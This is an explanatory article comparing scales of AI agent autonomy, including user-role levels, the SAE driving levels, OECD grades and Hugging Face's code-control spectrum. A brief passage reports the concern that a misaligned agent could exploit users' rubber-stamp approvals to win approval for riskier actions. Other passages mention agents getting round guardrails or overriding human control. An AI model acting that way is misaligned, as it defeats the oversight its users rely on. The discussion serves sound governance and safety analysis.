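# What AI agent autonomy levels are attached to: user roles, code, systems, products and deployments

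## What it means to give an agent an autonomy level

An AI agent is software built around one or more AI models that takes actions in an environment to carry out a request. For example, an agent asked to compare mortgage offers might open a browser, visit the lenders' sites, copy the figures into a spreadsheet and write a summary. A model, usually a large language model, selects the actions. The ordinary software around it, called orchestration code, passes it inputs, runs the tools it calls and determines when to stop. Agents differ in how much the person has to do while they work. Some wait for an instruction before every step, while others work for hours and return a finished result.

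Researchers and companies have proposed numbered scales to describe how much autonomy an agent has. A low number means that the person does most of the work or supervises all of it, and a high number means that the agent works more or less alone. Depending on the scale, the number describes the role left to the user, the share of a program's flow that the model controls, an AI system as a whole, a product on sale, or one configuration running in one place. Two people who agree on all the facts about an agent can therefore give it different levels.

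Part of the difficulty is that the word "agent" still has no widely accepted definition, as Lassiter and Bent (2026) note in *Defining AI Agents*. They compare OpenAI's description of agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf" with Anthropic's description of them as systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". OpenAI's wording is about what the person no longer has to do, while Anthropic's is about what the model controls inside the program, so software can meet one description and fail the other. For example, a fixed script might file invoices overnight and call a model once per invoice to read the amount. The script meets OpenAI's description because it does a job independently on somebody's behalf, but it fails Anthropic's because the model doesn't direct any of the process.

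This vagueness causes problems for users. In a study by Shome and colleagues, which Lassiter and Bent describe, some participants misunderstood when they had to take over from an agent, and some hesitated to type a prompt at all because they could not tell how much the agent would do in response. A good scale would let users know their role in advance.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines "agent" broadly enough for most purposes, as a compound software system that includes at least one AI model and that operates and takes actions in an environment. The "user" is whoever issues the initial request, and this can be another program. When a chatbot passes a medical question to a specialist agent, the chatbot is the specialist's user, even if the specialist then asks it a question, because the chatbot started the exchange.

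### Autonomy, agency and capability

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. They distinguish this from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. By "intention" they mean only an impetus to act. An agent's tools limit its agency, since it cannot carry out an action without the means to do so.

Feng and colleagues illustrate the difference between agency and autonomy with two agents. The first can only call a calculator, but it runs continuously in the background of an application, doing large volumes of sums without supervision, so it has low agency and high autonomy. The second has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback to help it choose its next actions, so it has more agency and less autonomy than the first. The number of tools an agent has therefore doesn't measure its autonomy,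 and a high autonomy level is a poor guide to how much damage it could do. The calculator agent can at worst get its sums wrong, while the agent with many tools might do real harm after one careless approval. Feng and colleagues call agency and autonomy two separate levers for governing agents, which seems right because taking away a tool has a different effect from adding a request for approval.

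Capability is a third property, which is how well a system performs tasks, regardless of how it is supervised. An agent that scores highly on benchmarks has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while a mediocre agent can have a lot of autonomy if its task is simple and well defined. Feng and colleagues concede that capability can influence autonomy, and few people would leave an agent alone with work that it usually gets wrong. But a developer can lower a very capable agent's autonomy without making it less capable.

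Lassiter and Bent define autonomy by capacity rather than by design. They treat it as one of five dimensions of "agenticness", alongside environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, goal-directed behaviour and temporal coherence, and define it as an agent's capacity to operate without external guidance. On that definition, a strong agent with orders to ask at every step keeps all its autonomy because it still has the capacity to act alone, while on the design-based definition it has hardly any. The design-based definition is more useful for predicting what an agent will do unprompted, because it takes the orders into account. The capacity-based definition is better suited to assessing what the agent could do if somebody removed the orders.

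### Unit and criterion

A scale of autonomy levels has to specify a unit of classification and a criterion. The unit is the thing that receives the level, which may be a system, a product, or a deployment (one configuration of model, prompts, tools and permissions running in one environment). The criterion is the property used to assign each unit a level.

User role is a criterion for assigning an autonomy level. It covers what the person or program that made the request does while the agent works, from steering every step to only watching. Raters use the role to assign a level to something else, although the phrase "user-role levels" suggests that the role itself has the level. The criterion alone does not determine what receives the level.

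Feng and colleagues, whose scale has five user roles, apply the same criterion to designs, a product and records of particular runs. For most of their paper they rate designs. They sketch five versions of an agent, one per level, all with the same model that can operate a computer, the same tools, a desktop machine shared with the user, and the same request about the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. In the lowest version, the user plans the research and the agent suggests search queries. In the highest, the agent delivers a complete report with figures, and the user can only watch or hit an off-switch. In a footnote, they class a product, OpenAI's Operator, as L2. Later they propose a test in which a standby user gives an agent no help at first and then more in each round, until the agent reaches a set success rate. This test bases the level on a record of the help given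 during those runs.

These numbers may not agree. Suppose an agent's interface lets the user edit its plan and take over its work at any moment, which makes it an L2 design. If the same agent can finish every test task without any input from the user, it is rated L5 on the test. Both ratings are correct, because the design rating describes the role the developer gave the user, while the test rating describes how much help the agent needed.

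In ordinary use, a product and a single session with it can also have different autonomy levels. Suppose a coding agent asks by default before it runs any command, and one customer turns the questions off and walks away. The product as shipped has a user who approves actions, but the user in that session approves nothing and can at most read the log afterwards. A claim about "the agent's level" is therefore incomplete without specifying whether it refers to the product or the session.

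### How the driving standard assigns its levels

The best-known levels of automation come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), commonly known as J3016. SAE International is an association of engineers in the aerospace, car and commercial-vehicle industries. Its standard defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation).

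J3016 defines its levels by how the work of driving is divided between the human and the driving automation system. That work includes the "dynamic driving task", which covers steering, controlling speed, watching the road, reacting to what appears on it and planning manoeuvres, but not choosing the destination. It also includes the "fallback", the response when the system fails or reaches the limits of its "operational design domain", the conditions it was designed for. At Level 1 the system either steers or controls speed. At Level 2 it does both, and the driver supervises. A Level 3 system performs the whole driving task within its domain, but a human must be ready to take over when prompted. A Level 4 system also performs the fallback, so no human has to be ready, and Level 5 removes the limits on the domain.

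In driving automation, levels apply to features, so a car's level at any given moment depends on which feature is engaged. SAE International gives the example of a vehicle with Level 1 cruise control, a Level 2 highway assistant, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature and Level 4 valet parking. Its owner can also drive it at Level 0 with everything off. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide on the website Newly Possible, also assigns levels to features rather than vehicles.

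BMW's 7 Series shows why the rule matters. In 2024 BMW began to offer a Level 2 and a Level 3 feature together in the car, a combination for which no carmaker had received approval before, according to BMW's *Road to autonomous driving*. On a motorway, at up to 130 km/h, the driver could engage the Level 2 feature, Highway Assistant, and let go of the wheel for long stretches, but had to keep watching the road. If traffic thickened and speed dropped below 60 km/h, the driver could switch to the Level 3 feature, Personal Pilot, and read, write messages or stream a video, provided that they could resume control within a few seconds of a prompt. Personal Pilot did not work in construction zones, at toll plazas, in rain or in wintry conditions below 3°C, according to BMW Blog's *BMW Explains Why It’s Dropping Level 3 Self-Driving Tech* (2026), so in a traffic jam on a cold enough morning the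 same car could offer nothing above Level 2. BMW has since dropped the Level 3 option from the updated 7 Series because too few customers bought it.

A single level for the whole car would have been misleading. "Level 3" would have described the equipment correctly, but for most of a fast motorway journey the driver still had to watch the road. "Level 2" would have hidden the fact that the driver was free to read in some traffic jams. SAE International rules out fractional levels such as 2.5 because they blur who is supposed to do what. It recommends calling a car that has the feature on board a "Level 3 ADS-equipped vehicle" (ADS stands for automated driving system) and a car that has it switched on a "Level 3 ADS-operated vehicle".

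An accurate description of a driving feature between Levels 1 and 4 has to give both its level and its domain, the conditions in which it operates. SAE International acknowledges that the division of labour and the domain are independent, but J3016 combines them in one set of numbers for simplicity. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, yet a Level 3 feature that handles mixed traffic and bad weather on open roads is much harder to build. SAE International says that Level 4 is not "better" than Level 3. Here too, autonomy is separate from capability, although J3016 avoids the word "autonomous", partly because in law autonomy means self-governance and even the most advanced driving systems obey their users' commands.

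### Three questions for any scale

J3016 specifies what a level is assigned to, what evidence determines it, and what changes invalidate it. These questions apply equally to a scale for agents.

The level belongs to the feature, as the BMW shows. SAE International holds that no practical set of tests could conclusively identify a feature's level. Instead, the manufacturer assigns one based on what it knows from design, development and testing. The level expresses a design intention, so a Level 4 feature on trial with a safety driver at the wheel is still Level 4. Likewise, the user of a Level 3 feature who has fallen asleep still has the role of standing ready, despite failing at it. This makes sense because people need to know their role before they set off, and they couldn't if the level changed with every lapse.

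Under J3016, outsiders depend heavily, but not entirely, on the manufacturer's word for a feature's level. A feature sold as Level 4 is a Level 3 feature if it sometimes relies on a remote human for the fallback. Facts about how a feature works can therefore show that its label is wrong, though an instance of poor performance on the road cannot. So only a change to the feature's design voids its level. Switching the feature off changes the level at which the car is running, but not the feature's own level.

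All of these answers are harder to apply to agents. A car has a few features, each named and described in the owner's manual. The person running an agent can swap the model, add a tool, rewrite the prompt or change a permission in minutes, and any of these edits may change what the user still has to do. Feng and colleagues therefore propose autonomy certificates that expire when an agent's configuration or environment changes, which would make them valid for far less time than a car feature's level.

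The choice of what to rate also affects how long a level stays accurate and what evidence can support it. A level for a whole product can stay accurate through many updates, but only if it ignores the settings that the user's role depends on, while a level for one deployment can state that role exactly but may be out of date by the next update. A developer's design document cannot show what happened in a particular customer's session, and the log of that session cannot establish the level of the whole product.

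## Levels defined by the user's role

People can use a scale based on the user's role to find out, before they start an agent, what they will have to do while it works. Feng and colleagues distinguish five roles: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. All five terms describe the user, not the agent. This is easy to forget because another scale, by Morris and colleagues, uses "consultant" and "collaborator" for the AI's roles, as Lassiter and Bent show in their survey.

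### One request at five levels

Feng and colleagues illustrate the roles with five versions of one research agent, all asked about the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. Every version can browse the web, run code and write documents, and only the user's role differs.

At Level 1 the user is an operator. The user breaks the request into smaller tasks and decides what to do next, even if the agent could plan well itself. The agent offers help as the user moves between applications. It suggests queries in a search engine, summarizes a report when the user clicks or presses a keyboard shortcut, looks for literature related to a concept the user highlights, and suggests completions in a code editor. A Level 1 agent must let the user manage the planning, and must act only when the user calls on it or approves something it has suggested. It also leaves decisions that depend on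 the user's preferences, such as which data sources to trust, to the user. Feng and colleagues recommend this level for high-stakes expert work, where a wrong action could have serious consequences or leave it unclear who is accountable, and for people who are trying to learn a skill.

At Level 2, the user is a collaborator who shares the planning and the work with the agent. The agent drafts a plan, and the user adds, deletes or rewrites steps directly and decides who does what. In the example, the user hands over the reading and summarising but keeps the hypotheses and the data analysis, and the two work in parallel. When the agent reports a paywall, the user tells it to skip the article. Both put their findings in a shared document, where the user can change whatever the agent has written. If the agent starts searching in circles or citing papers that don't exist, the user can take over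 its work. This level requires a way for either side to hand control to the other and a shared view of progress. Unlike at Level 1, the agent has jobs of its own, so it can handle longer workflows but may be busy when the user wants it. The user and the agent communicate more often at this level than at any other.

At Level 3 the agent takes over the planning and most of the work, and the user becomes a consultant. Suppose the agent proposes a broad literature review, a closer reading of a few works, a set of research questions and a search for data to answer them, but the user wants to see the questions before moving on to data. A collaborator would delete the last step, but a consultant has to tell the agent, which then regenerates the plan without it. As the work goes on, the agent asks which areas of the literature deserve more attention and checks its references with the user. The user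 can comment, pause the agent and have earlier steps redone, but may have no way to take control or edit the output. Level 3 therefore requires an interface that lets the user give detailed feedback, not just a yes or no. At Level 2 the user has to learn which jobs the agent is good at, while at Level 3 the agent has to do most of the learning, about what the user knows and when to ask. Feng and colleagues think this may take a training period.

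At Level 4, the user is an approver, whom the agent contacts only when it is stuck or wants permission for something consequential. The user can list in advance the actions that need approval, such as anything involving a login screen. The agent displays its plan but doesn't wait for comments. When writing a report, it picks the sources, asks for passwords where it needs them and ignores other articles it can't open. It also chooses the datasets, and contacts the user only when an analysis tool requires an API key, a code that gives software access to an online service. If the user has no key, the agent changes the analysis. Before writing, it proposes a casual document with bullet points and asks for confirmation, whereas a Level 3 agent might have asked what the user wanted from the report. A Level 4 agent must request approval for consequential actions and let the user adjust the conditions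 for approval. Feng and colleagues consider this level ideal for tasks with many small decisions that would each do little damage if they went wrong. They also warn that an agent holding the user's passwords gives attackers more targets.

The observer at Level 5 does nothing after making the request. The agent plans, gathers data from government agencies and earlier economics papers, writes the analysis code and rewrites the report several times. When something blocks it, it keeps trying or finds a way around. The user can read the activity log, but the only required control is an emergency off-switch. Feng and colleagues suspect that the risks of such agents outweigh the benefits in most cases, because small errors can compound when nobody corrects them. They think Level 5 may be justified where the material is so complex that the user's intervention would make the result worse, or where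 the agent runs in a closed environment and its actions can't affect anything outside.

Feng and colleagues also placed existing systems on the scale, going by public releases and demonstrations as of June 2025:

- Level 1: ChatGPT Canvas, Microsoft Copilot and IdeaSynth, a research tool for developing ideas
- Level 2: OpenAI's Operator and two research systems, Cocoa and Co-Gym
- Level 3: Gemini Deep Research, Replit Agent and GitHub Copilot's agent
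- Level 4: SWE-agent, Manus and Devin
- Level 5: Voyager, which plays Minecraft, and The AI Scientist, which automates research

These placements are now dated, since a vendor can add an editable plan or remove an approval step in an ordinary update, and either change could move a product to another level. The list still shows which systems were at the top of the scale at the time. Both Level 5 examples were research systems rather than commercial products, and one acted only inside a game.

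### Autonomy as a design choice

The model, tools and environment stay the same throughout the example, so the difference between Level 1 and Level 5 comes from what the developer lets the user do and what the developer makes the agent wait for, not from the agent's ability. Feng and colleagues conclude that powerful models are useful at every level, whereas earlier frameworks suggested that they belong at the higher ones.

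The main advantage of defining levels by the user's role is that the developer of a strong agent can deliberately choose a low level and give a reason for it. For example, somebody practising a language learns little from an agent that produces full translations, however good they are. A lawyer who has to answer for a filing may want to make every decision in it. On a scale that measured ability, both would seem to be using an inferior product, even though a low level suits their purpose.

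The example is a thought experiment. Feng and colleagues describe what the five versions might look like, and say they are not recommending how to build them. The example makes it plausible that one agent could operate at any of the five levels, but it can't show that all five versions would write equally good reports. Developers also have more freedom to lower an agent's level than to raise it. They can always make a capable agent ask more questions, but a weak agent redesigned to ask none, which would put it at Level 5, would probably write bad reports.

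A level based on the user's role is fairly easy to check from the outside, because most of the controls each level requires are visible. A reviewer can see whether there is a button for taking over, a way to edit the plan or an off-switch. Upgrading the model doesn't change these controls, so the level can stay the same even though any measure of ability would change. But adding one button can change the user's role from consultant to collaborator.

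This stability is weaker in the middle of the scale. At Level 1 the software can guarantee that the agent does nothing until the user calls on it, and at Level 5 it can guarantee that the agent never asks the user anything. At Levels 3 and 4, much depends on how the agent judges when to consult the user and which actions are consequential, both of which Feng and colleagues list as open problems. If a new model consults the user half as often as the old one, the user's role has changed even though the interface looks the same.

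### When an agent asks before every step

One common design has no clear place on the scale. Suppose the economics agent plans the whole report by itself but asks permission before every search, download and line of code, and the user can only answer yes or no. The user's role suggests Level 4, which is named "approver". But approval before actions is also among the controls required for Level 1, and Feng and colleagues give an agent that must consult its user before each action as an example of low autonomy.

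On a strict reading, the agent doesn't fit any of the five descriptions:

- At Level 1 the user has to manage the planning, and here the agent does.
- At Level 2 the user can edit the plan and take over, and here they can do neither.
- Level 3 requires richer feedback than a yes or a no.
- A Level 4 agent contacts its user only about obstacles and consequential actions, and opening a search page is neither.
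- At Level 5 there are no approvals at all.

To give the agent a level, a rater has to relax one of these conditions. The choice depends on whether planning or the frequency of approval matters more.

Planning seems the better criterion. A programmer who accepts or rejects each code completion approves everything the agent contributes, as the user of the economics agent does, so approvals alone don't distinguish their roles. But the programmer also decided what to build, which file to open and what to write next, while the other user has decided nothing since making the request. Classifying them by who plans puts the programmer at Level 1 and the user of the economics agent at Level 4.

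The compulsory controls for Level 4 also suggest that the level doesn't depend on how often the user approves actions. They include conditions for approval that the user can adjust, and a cautious user might set them to cover every action. If frequency decided the level, changing that setting would move the agent from Level 4 to Level 1, even though the agent would still do all the planning. A user who keeps refusing gets some influence over the plan. In the Level 4 example, the agent offers other formats for the report if the user rejects the first one. But choosing among an agent's proposals gives the user much less control than deciding what the work should be.

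This solution gives an agent that interrupts its user 300 times a higher number than a Level 3 agent that consults its user five times, which is odd because the first agent involves its user more. This happens because the scale combines two properties, who plans and how often the agent stops, on the assumption that they change together. They usually do, but a single number isn't enough for agents like this one. A user would know what to expect from "Level 4, with approval for every action".

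### Four grades of action autonomy

A simpler scale that also sorts by what the human does comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, an intergovernmental body that advises its member countries on policy. The OECD (2022), in its *Framework for the Classification of AI Systems*, defines a system's autonomy as the degree to which it can act without human involvement. It distinguishes four grades, using a typology that originated in aviation:

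- No-action autonomy, or "human support": the system cannot act on its output, and a person uses or disregards it at will.
- Low-action autonomy, or "human-in-the-loop": the system acts if the human agrees.
- Medium-action autonomy, or "human-on-the-loop": the system acts unless the human vetoes.
- High-action autonomy, or "human-out-of-the-loop": the system acts without human involvement.

An agent that asks before every step clearly has low-action autonomy, because these grades don't take planning into account. For the same reason, the programmer with the code completions and the user of the economics agent fall in the same grade. The table applies both scales to some simple designs.

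| What the agent does | Level by user role | OECD grade |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts an email on request, which the user may copy or ignore | 1 | No-action |
| Suggests code and inserts what the programmer accepts | 1 | Low |
| Plans everything and asks before every action | 4, if planning decides | Low |
| Plans everything and asks only before payments | 4 | Low for payments, high for the rest |
| Announces each action and carries it out after a minute unless the user objects | No clear match | Medium |
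| Works alone, with a log and an off-switch | 5 | High, or medium if the off-switch counts as a veto |

The agent that asks only before payments gets two grades because the OECD's wording suits systems that produce one recommendation at a time. An agent may take hundreds of actions for one request, some with permission and some without. A rater could grade each kind of action separately, which is accurate but leaves the agent without a single grade. The five user roles avoid this problem because a role describes the whole job.

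Each scale also lacks a category that the other has. The OECD has a grade for a person whose only power is to object. Feng and colleagues have no such role, because their collaborators and consultants can contribute ideas as well as interrupt the agent, and their observers can only shut everything down. The OECD grades describe permission well, but none covers shared work, in which a user and an agent divide a project between them.

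One of the OECD's examples shows that a system's autonomy grade depends on how the system is used. The OECD's framework includes a credit-scoring system, a "recommendation engine" that helps to judge whether a loan applicant is likely to repay. In a presentation of the framework, the OECD (2022) gives credit-scoring systems medium-action autonomy and lists a bank employee as the user. This grade fits a bank where the system's decision stands unless the employee overrules it. The same software would have no-action autonomy at a bank where the employee looks at the score and then decides freely. This is consistent with the framework's purpose, which is to classify applications of AI in specific, real-world contexts.

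The OECD still uses the four grades in its paper on agents, *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026), according to PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*. The paper separates autonomy from agency, as Feng and colleagues do, but its definition of agency is more demanding. For the OECD, agency involves forming goals independently, reasoning over the long term and adapting a strategy, so a thermostat can have autonomy without agency. The OECD may still classify agents in other ways, since a post on its website about the paper, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, mentions that future work could provide classifications by level of autonomy.

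### Whose role counts

Lassiter and Bent describe both scales as user-centric, but they refer to different people. The OECD refers to "the human", who could be anyone. For Feng and colleagues, the user is whoever issued the initial request. There is no difference when one person makes the request and does all the supervising, but in an organisation these are often separate jobs.

Suppose an employee asks an agent to renew her company's software licences. After that she can only read the log or press the off-switch, but the agent must get her manager's permission before it makes any payment. She is the user because she made the request, and her role is that of an observer. Taken literally, the definition based on the user's role makes the agent Level 5, but by the OECD's wording its payments have low-action autonomy because a human has to agree to them.

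Rating the agent separately for each person, as Level 5 for the employee and Level 4 for her manager, would be more useful than counting the manager as a second user and giving the agent a single level based on everybody's involvement. Roles are used so that people can learn what they have to do, which is different for the employee and her manager. With a single rating of Level 4, the employee would expect the agent to ask her questions when it won't.

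The user can also be a program. Suppose somebody asks an agent for a market report, and the agent delegates data collection to a helper agent, checking each download before allowing it. The main agent is the helper's user and acts as its approver, so the helper is at Level 4 at most. On the OECD's scale, the helper has high-action autonomy because software approves its downloads and no human sees them.

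Feng and colleagues deliberately count programs as users, which makes sense for people who build systems out of several agents. If every agent in a system is at Level 1, they all wait for an operator to give them work. If every agent is at Level 5, they may communicate so little that developers find the system hard to steer, debug and audit. To combine agents well, a developer has to know how each one behaves towards whatever calls it, whether that is a person or a program.

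However, the helper's level can mislead readers about human oversight. "Level 1" or "Level 2" sounds closely supervised, but the supervisor may be another model that nobody is watching. Finding out how much control people have requires tracing the chain of requests back to a human and looking at that person's role. If the main agent works at Level 5 and nobody else supervises the helper, no human is directing the helper's work, whatever the helper's level.

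### Approval without attention

Feng and colleagues note that users at Level 4 may lose interest and approve actions without thinking about them, which they call "rubber stamping". Such users may approve something they would have refused if they had read it. A misaligned agent, meaning one whose objective conflicts with its user's, might even exploit this boredom to gradually persuade the user to approve riskier actions. Feng and colleagues leave open how to prevent either problem.

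If the level describes an agent's design, the user's inattention doesn't change it. A user who approves everything without reading it is still an approver, just as a driver who falls asleep is still supposed to be ready to take over. Two agents at the same level may therefore get very different amounts of actual supervision.

The OECD's grades have the same weakness. Three people could use the same agent with different powers over it. One must approve each action and always does, another can veto any action but never does, and the third has no say. The agent will carry out the same actions for all three, but its grades will be low, medium and high. The distinctions matter only if a user might refuse an action. Feng and colleagues make a similar point about companies' safety frameworks, some of which set risk thresholds by what an agent can do autonomously, such as earning money. They argue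 that a Level 4 agent that can earn money after one simple approval poses similar risks to a Level 5 agent that earns it unaided.

Asking less often might help users notice a dangerous request, since people may read five requests more carefully than 300. At Level 4 the user can choose in advance which actions need approval, but few users could foresee every dangerous action in a long task. The agent has to recognise the other consequential actions itself, and Feng and colleagues doubt that it can do so reliably. An agent that makes few requests may therefore never ask about a dangerous action.

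Another possibility is to ask open questions, which in effect means moving down to Level 3. A user can approve a proposed report format without thinking, but has to think at least briefly to answer "What do you want this report to help you decide?" A bored user can still type "you choose", and open questions take up time that many people adopted an agent to save. We would need records of real sessions, not just the design of the roles, to learn how often people approve without reading and whether open questions would hold their attention for longer.

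## Levels defined by how much of the program the model controls

A program's flow is the order in which a computer carries out the program's instructions. Most programs branch, doing one thing if a condition holds and something else if it doesn't. They also loop, repeating some instructions until it is time to stop, and call functions, which are named blocks of instructions that each do one job, such as sending an email. In ordinary software, a programmer decides in advance what will make the program branch, stop looping or call a function. In an agent, a model can make some of these decisions while the program runs.

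A scale can set its levels by the model's share of these decisions. The level then describes the program and may not refer to the user at all. One such scale comes from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and publishes software for using them. At the end of 2024, its engineers Aymeric Roucher, Merve Noyan and Thomas Wolf introduced smolagents, a library for building agents. InfoQ (2025), a news site for software developers, reports their view that agents differ from other programs that contain a language model because the model's output controls the workflow.

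Hugging Face's *What are agents?*, a page of the library's documentation, describes the model's control of the program as a continuous spectrum and marks points along it with up to three stars. Hugging Face's *AI Agents Are Here. What Now?* (2025), an essay on the ethics of agents, adapts the spectrum into five levels, from no stars to four, and adds a column on who controls what. Hugging Face uses "agency" to mean what the model decides inside the program, whereas Feng and colleagues use it to mean the capacity to act.

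### From simple processor to fully autonomous agent

Hugging Face's documentation includes the example of a website that sells surfing trips, and a version of it can illustrate all five levels.

At the lowest level, the simple processor, the program sends text to a model and prints whatever comes back. On the surfing website, it might put a one-line summary above each customer's message. A bad summary could mislead the staff, but the program would still do the same things in the same order, because the developer controls everything it can do and when.

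A router lets the model choose which branch of the program runs. For example, the model might read each message and send questions about the trips to a search of the company's information pages, and sales enquiries to a contact form. The developer has written both branches and so controls what the program can do, while the model controls when each branch runs.

At the tool-call level, the model supplies a function's name and inputs, and the program runs the function. If a customer asks about the waves on Tuesday, the model might pick the weather function and fill in the beach and the date. According to the essay, the developer controls which functions exist and when they run, and the system controls how they run.

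A multi-step agent runs in a loop, and the program carries out another step as long as the model judges there is more to do. Hugging Face gives the example of a customer who could arrive on Monday but has forgotten a passport, may not get there until Wednesday, and wants to know about surfing on Tuesday morning with cancellation insurance. No programmer would have written a branch for that request. The model can look up the forecast, then the travel distance, then which employees are free. The program adds each result to a running record, which the model uses to choose the next step or to stop. The developer controls the high-level functions, and the system controls which to use, when and how.

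A fully autonomous agent follows a single instruction to write and run new code for the user's request. For example, the model might write a short program that collects the forecasts for every beach, ranks them and drafts an email about the best one, instead of calling the weather function for one beach after another. The developer still defines some high-level functions, but the system controls all the possible functions and when they run.

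These levels are not strictly cumulative. In the essay, the model controls timing in a router, the developer controls it in a tool call, and the model controls it again in a multi-step agent. The documentation gives tool calls and multi-step agents the same two stars. The pattern for the top level doesn't contain a loop, so a program that asks a model for code to draw a chart, runs the code once and stops counts as fully autonomous, one level above an agent that spends all night answering email with functions from a fixed list.

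The levels also don't follow the user's role. The overnight invoice script, which doesn't meet Anthropic's definition of an agent, is a simple processor. But it would be at the top of a scale based on the user's role, because its user can only watch.

A level of this kind changes only when the structure of the code changes. If a developer replaces the model with a much better one, the program stays at the same level because it leaves the same decisions to the model. Adding a loop can raise the level even if the interface stays the same. Determining the level therefore means examining the code, which most users never see.

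### Two definitions of the top level

The essay defines full autonomy in two ways. The top level in its table is for a model that "writes and executes new code", but in the text Hugging Face warns against agents that can write and run their own code "beyond constrained code options controlled by the developer". The extra condition matters for coding agents that work in a sandbox, an environment that limits what running code can reach.

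Suppose a coding agent has a copy of a company's software in a sandbox with no internet connection and no passwords. It writes code, runs it, reads the error messages and tries again. The agent is fully autonomous by the table's definition, despite the sandbox. The longer definition is ambiguous. If "constrained code options" means a set of code that the developer has approved, the agent is still fully autonomous, because nobody approved what it writes. If the phrase covers any limit the developer puts on the code, the sandbox counts as a constraint and the agent is only a multi-step agent.

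Hugging Face's warning that fully autonomous agents would be able to override all human control makes more sense if the sandbox counts toward an agent's level. An agent that can't affect anything outside its sandbox can't override all human control, because a person can delete the sandbox and everything in it. But the agent's level then depends on how secure the sandbox is, which a reader can't tell from the pattern of the program.

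The shorter definition also makes an agent's level depend heavily on the format of the model's output. Many agents request functions in JSON, a structured format, by giving a name and some inputs. Others write their requests as code, which Hugging Face recommends because code makes it easier to nest actions, store results and reuse earlier work. Two versions of the surfing agent could have the same functions and access to nothing else. The JSON version would request five forecasts in five steps, while the code version would write a loop that fetches all five. Both could reach the same things, but only the code version would be fully autonomous by the table's definition.

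A developer can also give a multi-step agent the power to run new code without appearing to, by including a function that runs any command the model enters. Formally, the model is filling in an input to an approved function, but that input can be an entire program. A rater who looked only for a loop with a fixed list of functions would put this agent a level too low.

| What the agent does | By the table's definition | If the developer's constraints count |
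|---|---|---|
| Calls functions from a fixed list in a loop | Multi-step | Multi-step |
| Writes code that can use only those functions | Fully autonomous | Multi-step |
| Runs any code it writes, in a sandbox without internet access | Fully autonomous | Multi-step, if a sandbox is a constraint |
| Runs any code it writes on the user's own computer | Fully autonomous | Fully autonomous |
| Does the same but asks the user before each command | Fully autonomous | Unclear, since the user imposes the limit |

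By the table's definition, the ordinary coding agents of 2026 are all at the highest level, because they routinely run the code they write. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, Osmani (2026) names two of them, Claude Code and Codex, as examples of engineers' move from prompting a model to operating agents. He recommends low autonomy for limiting risk and keeping changes reversible, and higher autonomy for explicit activities. In his account, an engineer chooses how much autonomy to allow for each task. That choice rarely changes the level on Hugging Face's scale, because an agent that runs new code counts as fully autonomous even under close supervision.

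The scale therefore doesn't show whether an agent needs approval to act, which is one of the distinctions that matter most to the people who deploy these agents. The Cloud Security Alliance, a computer security industry body, contrasts a chatbot that suggests responses for a person to review with a system that changes code in live services without approval for individual actions. Two coding agents would both have four stars even if one asked before every command and the other never asked.

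The choice of definition also affects the meaning of the main recommendation in Hugging Face's essay, that nobody develop fully autonomous agents. By the shorter definition, this would rule out ordinary coding agents and many agents that people build with Hugging Face's own library. *smolagents 1.25.0* (Roucher, 2026) advertises "first-class support" for agents that write their actions in code, with a choice of sandboxes to run them in. The essay adapts its table from the introduction to that library, so the recommendation was probably not meant to condemn the library's main feature. It is more plausible if it covers only agents whose code escapes the developer's constraints.

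### Ceded control and risk

Hugging Face supports the recommendation by arguing that the more control a user gives up, the more risks arise. Its essay covers values that an agent might serve or harm, including accuracy, privacy, security and safety. Actions that are safe separately might do harm together. An agent might get round a guardrail, or a badly specified guardrail might itself cause problems. An agent that can operate a computer as a person does could delete files or spend money on a stored credit card without setting off any warning. One failure can lead to others, for example when a safety problem exposes private data. But Hugging Face accepts that the benefits of partly autonomous agents may outweigh the risks, depending on their level of autonomy, their tasks and how people control them.

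The argument is most convincing when it compares a fixed list of functions with unrestricted code. A developer can go through a list, delete whatever looks dangerous and test the rest, but nobody can check every program that a model might write. The developer of an agent with unrestricted code therefore knows less in advance about what it could do, even if it never does any damage.

The claim that risk rises with autonomy is more general, though. The scale supports it only if an agent at each level takes more control from people than one at the level below, and if this makes harm more likely or more serious. The unclear order of the router and the tool call is a minor problem. A larger problem is that the argument is about control the user gives up, while the table divides control between the developer and the system. For example, a customer on a website has almost no control over a simple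 processor that somebody else wrote, while a programmer who reads every command before allowing it has a good deal of control over a four-star agent.

The damage an agent can do also depends on its tools, as the agent that can only call a calculator illustrates. Hugging Face gives the example of an agent with access to a bank account, which could drain the account. A single call to a payment function would be enough, so the agent could be two levels below the top. Isolating the effect of the model's control over the program's flow would require building versions of one agent at different levels, giving them the same data and permissions, and comparing what went wrong. Hugging Face instead argues from examples, which make it reasonable to expect more risk from more control when everything else is equal, but don't show how much of the danger comes from that control and how much from the tools.

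### Scoring an agent from its code

Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, also rate an agent by reading its orchestration code without running it, but they grade tools, sandboxes and approvals separately. They assess what they call decision autonomy, the ability of an AI system to carry out decisions without human oversight.

Cihon and colleagues developed the method on AutoGen, an open-source framework for building systems of one or more agents that exchange messages and use tools. More than 2,300 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, depended on AutoGen at the time. They grade five attributes: actions and environment, which make up an agent's impact, and orchestration, human involvement and observability, which make up people's oversight of it.

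| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Ready-made tools for specific actions | Runs code, so any action is possible |
| Environment | Limits on internet access, memory and computing power | A container that protects the host computer | Access to the internet and the host computer |
| Orchestration | Agents interact in a predetermined order | Flexible order, with a limit on the number of interactions | No limit |
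| Human in the loop | Agents always consult the user | Agents consult the user about when to stop | Agents never consult the user |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs |

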